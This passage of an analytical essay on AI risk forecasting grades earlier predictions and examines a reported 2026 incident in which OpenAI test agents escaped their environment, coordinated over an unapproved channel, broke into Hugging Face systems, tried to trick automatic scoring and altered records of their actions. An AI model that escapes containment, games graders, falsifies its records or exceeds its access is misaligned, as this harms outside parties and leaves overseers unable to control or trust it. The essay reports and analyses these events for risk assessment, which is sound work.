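Readers of the group's assessment raised similar doubts. In the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one observed that nobody can grade a claim that an AI shares its developers' goals until something goes wrong. Another doubted that better scores on coding tasks show how close AI is to doing the whole job of a software engineer. A third pointed to an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which was far off overall even though it came close on company spending and the price of computing. It assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%.

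A two-year scorecard for another well-known forecast, *Situational Awareness*, has the same limit. It marks some early claims right or wrong, but lists the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as "pending". A slower pace doesn't disprove those steps either. It considerably lowers the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2027, but the chance of one by 2040 may hardly change unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

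### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report and an outside review by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible only about a week later.

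At first the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a test of hacking skills, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The August review found that they could already produce answers by cheating, and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also altered records of what they had done. OpenAI had given them a lot of time and some tasks that may have been impossible, and had run them without the safeguards it uses in public products.

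If the incident is treated as a precursor, it bears on several steps of the takeover stories. In Karnofsky's story, AI systems learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to behave, and the agents' efforts to hide their cheating resemble that. Large numbers of agents worked together towards something their developer hadn't intended, got out of a controlled environment and escaped notice for days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

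The incident is much weaker evidence about the later steps. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from seeking lasting power over people. The incident also didn't show whether OpenAI could have stopped agents that were trying to survive. The fourth premise in Carlsmith's chain requires deployed systems and damage of around $1 trillion, but this incident happened in a test and did far less damage.

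How much a reader should change her estimate when a step is confirmed depends on how likely she thought that step was. Suppose her takeover scenario has three steps: agents evade their developers on a large scale, they seek lasting power, and nobody can stop them. She gave these steps probabilities of 30%, 10% and 20%, which multiply to 0.6%. Once the first step is certain, her estimate rises to 2%. A second reader who gave the first step 90% and the others the same probabilities would only go from 1.8% to 2%.

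Both readers should also reconsider the 10%. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer for a test score. If the readers had pictured evasion as the work of AI that wanted power, this is a reason to think it is more common than they believed and less often a sign of larger ambitions. If they halve the 10%, both end at 1%, which is higher than the first reader's original estimate and lower than the second's.

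As far as the published accounts show, the damage was modest more because of the agents' goals than because of any barrier OpenAI had put in their way. The incident was therefore closer to a vulnerable near miss than a resilient one, and the modest damage is not reassuring in itself. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests. Outsiders could check these barriers by setting agents a similar task inside a sealed copy of the system and timing how long the company takes to notice. Agents that carried on after the test had ended, or hid copies of themselves from the people shutting them down, would be a more serious precursor.
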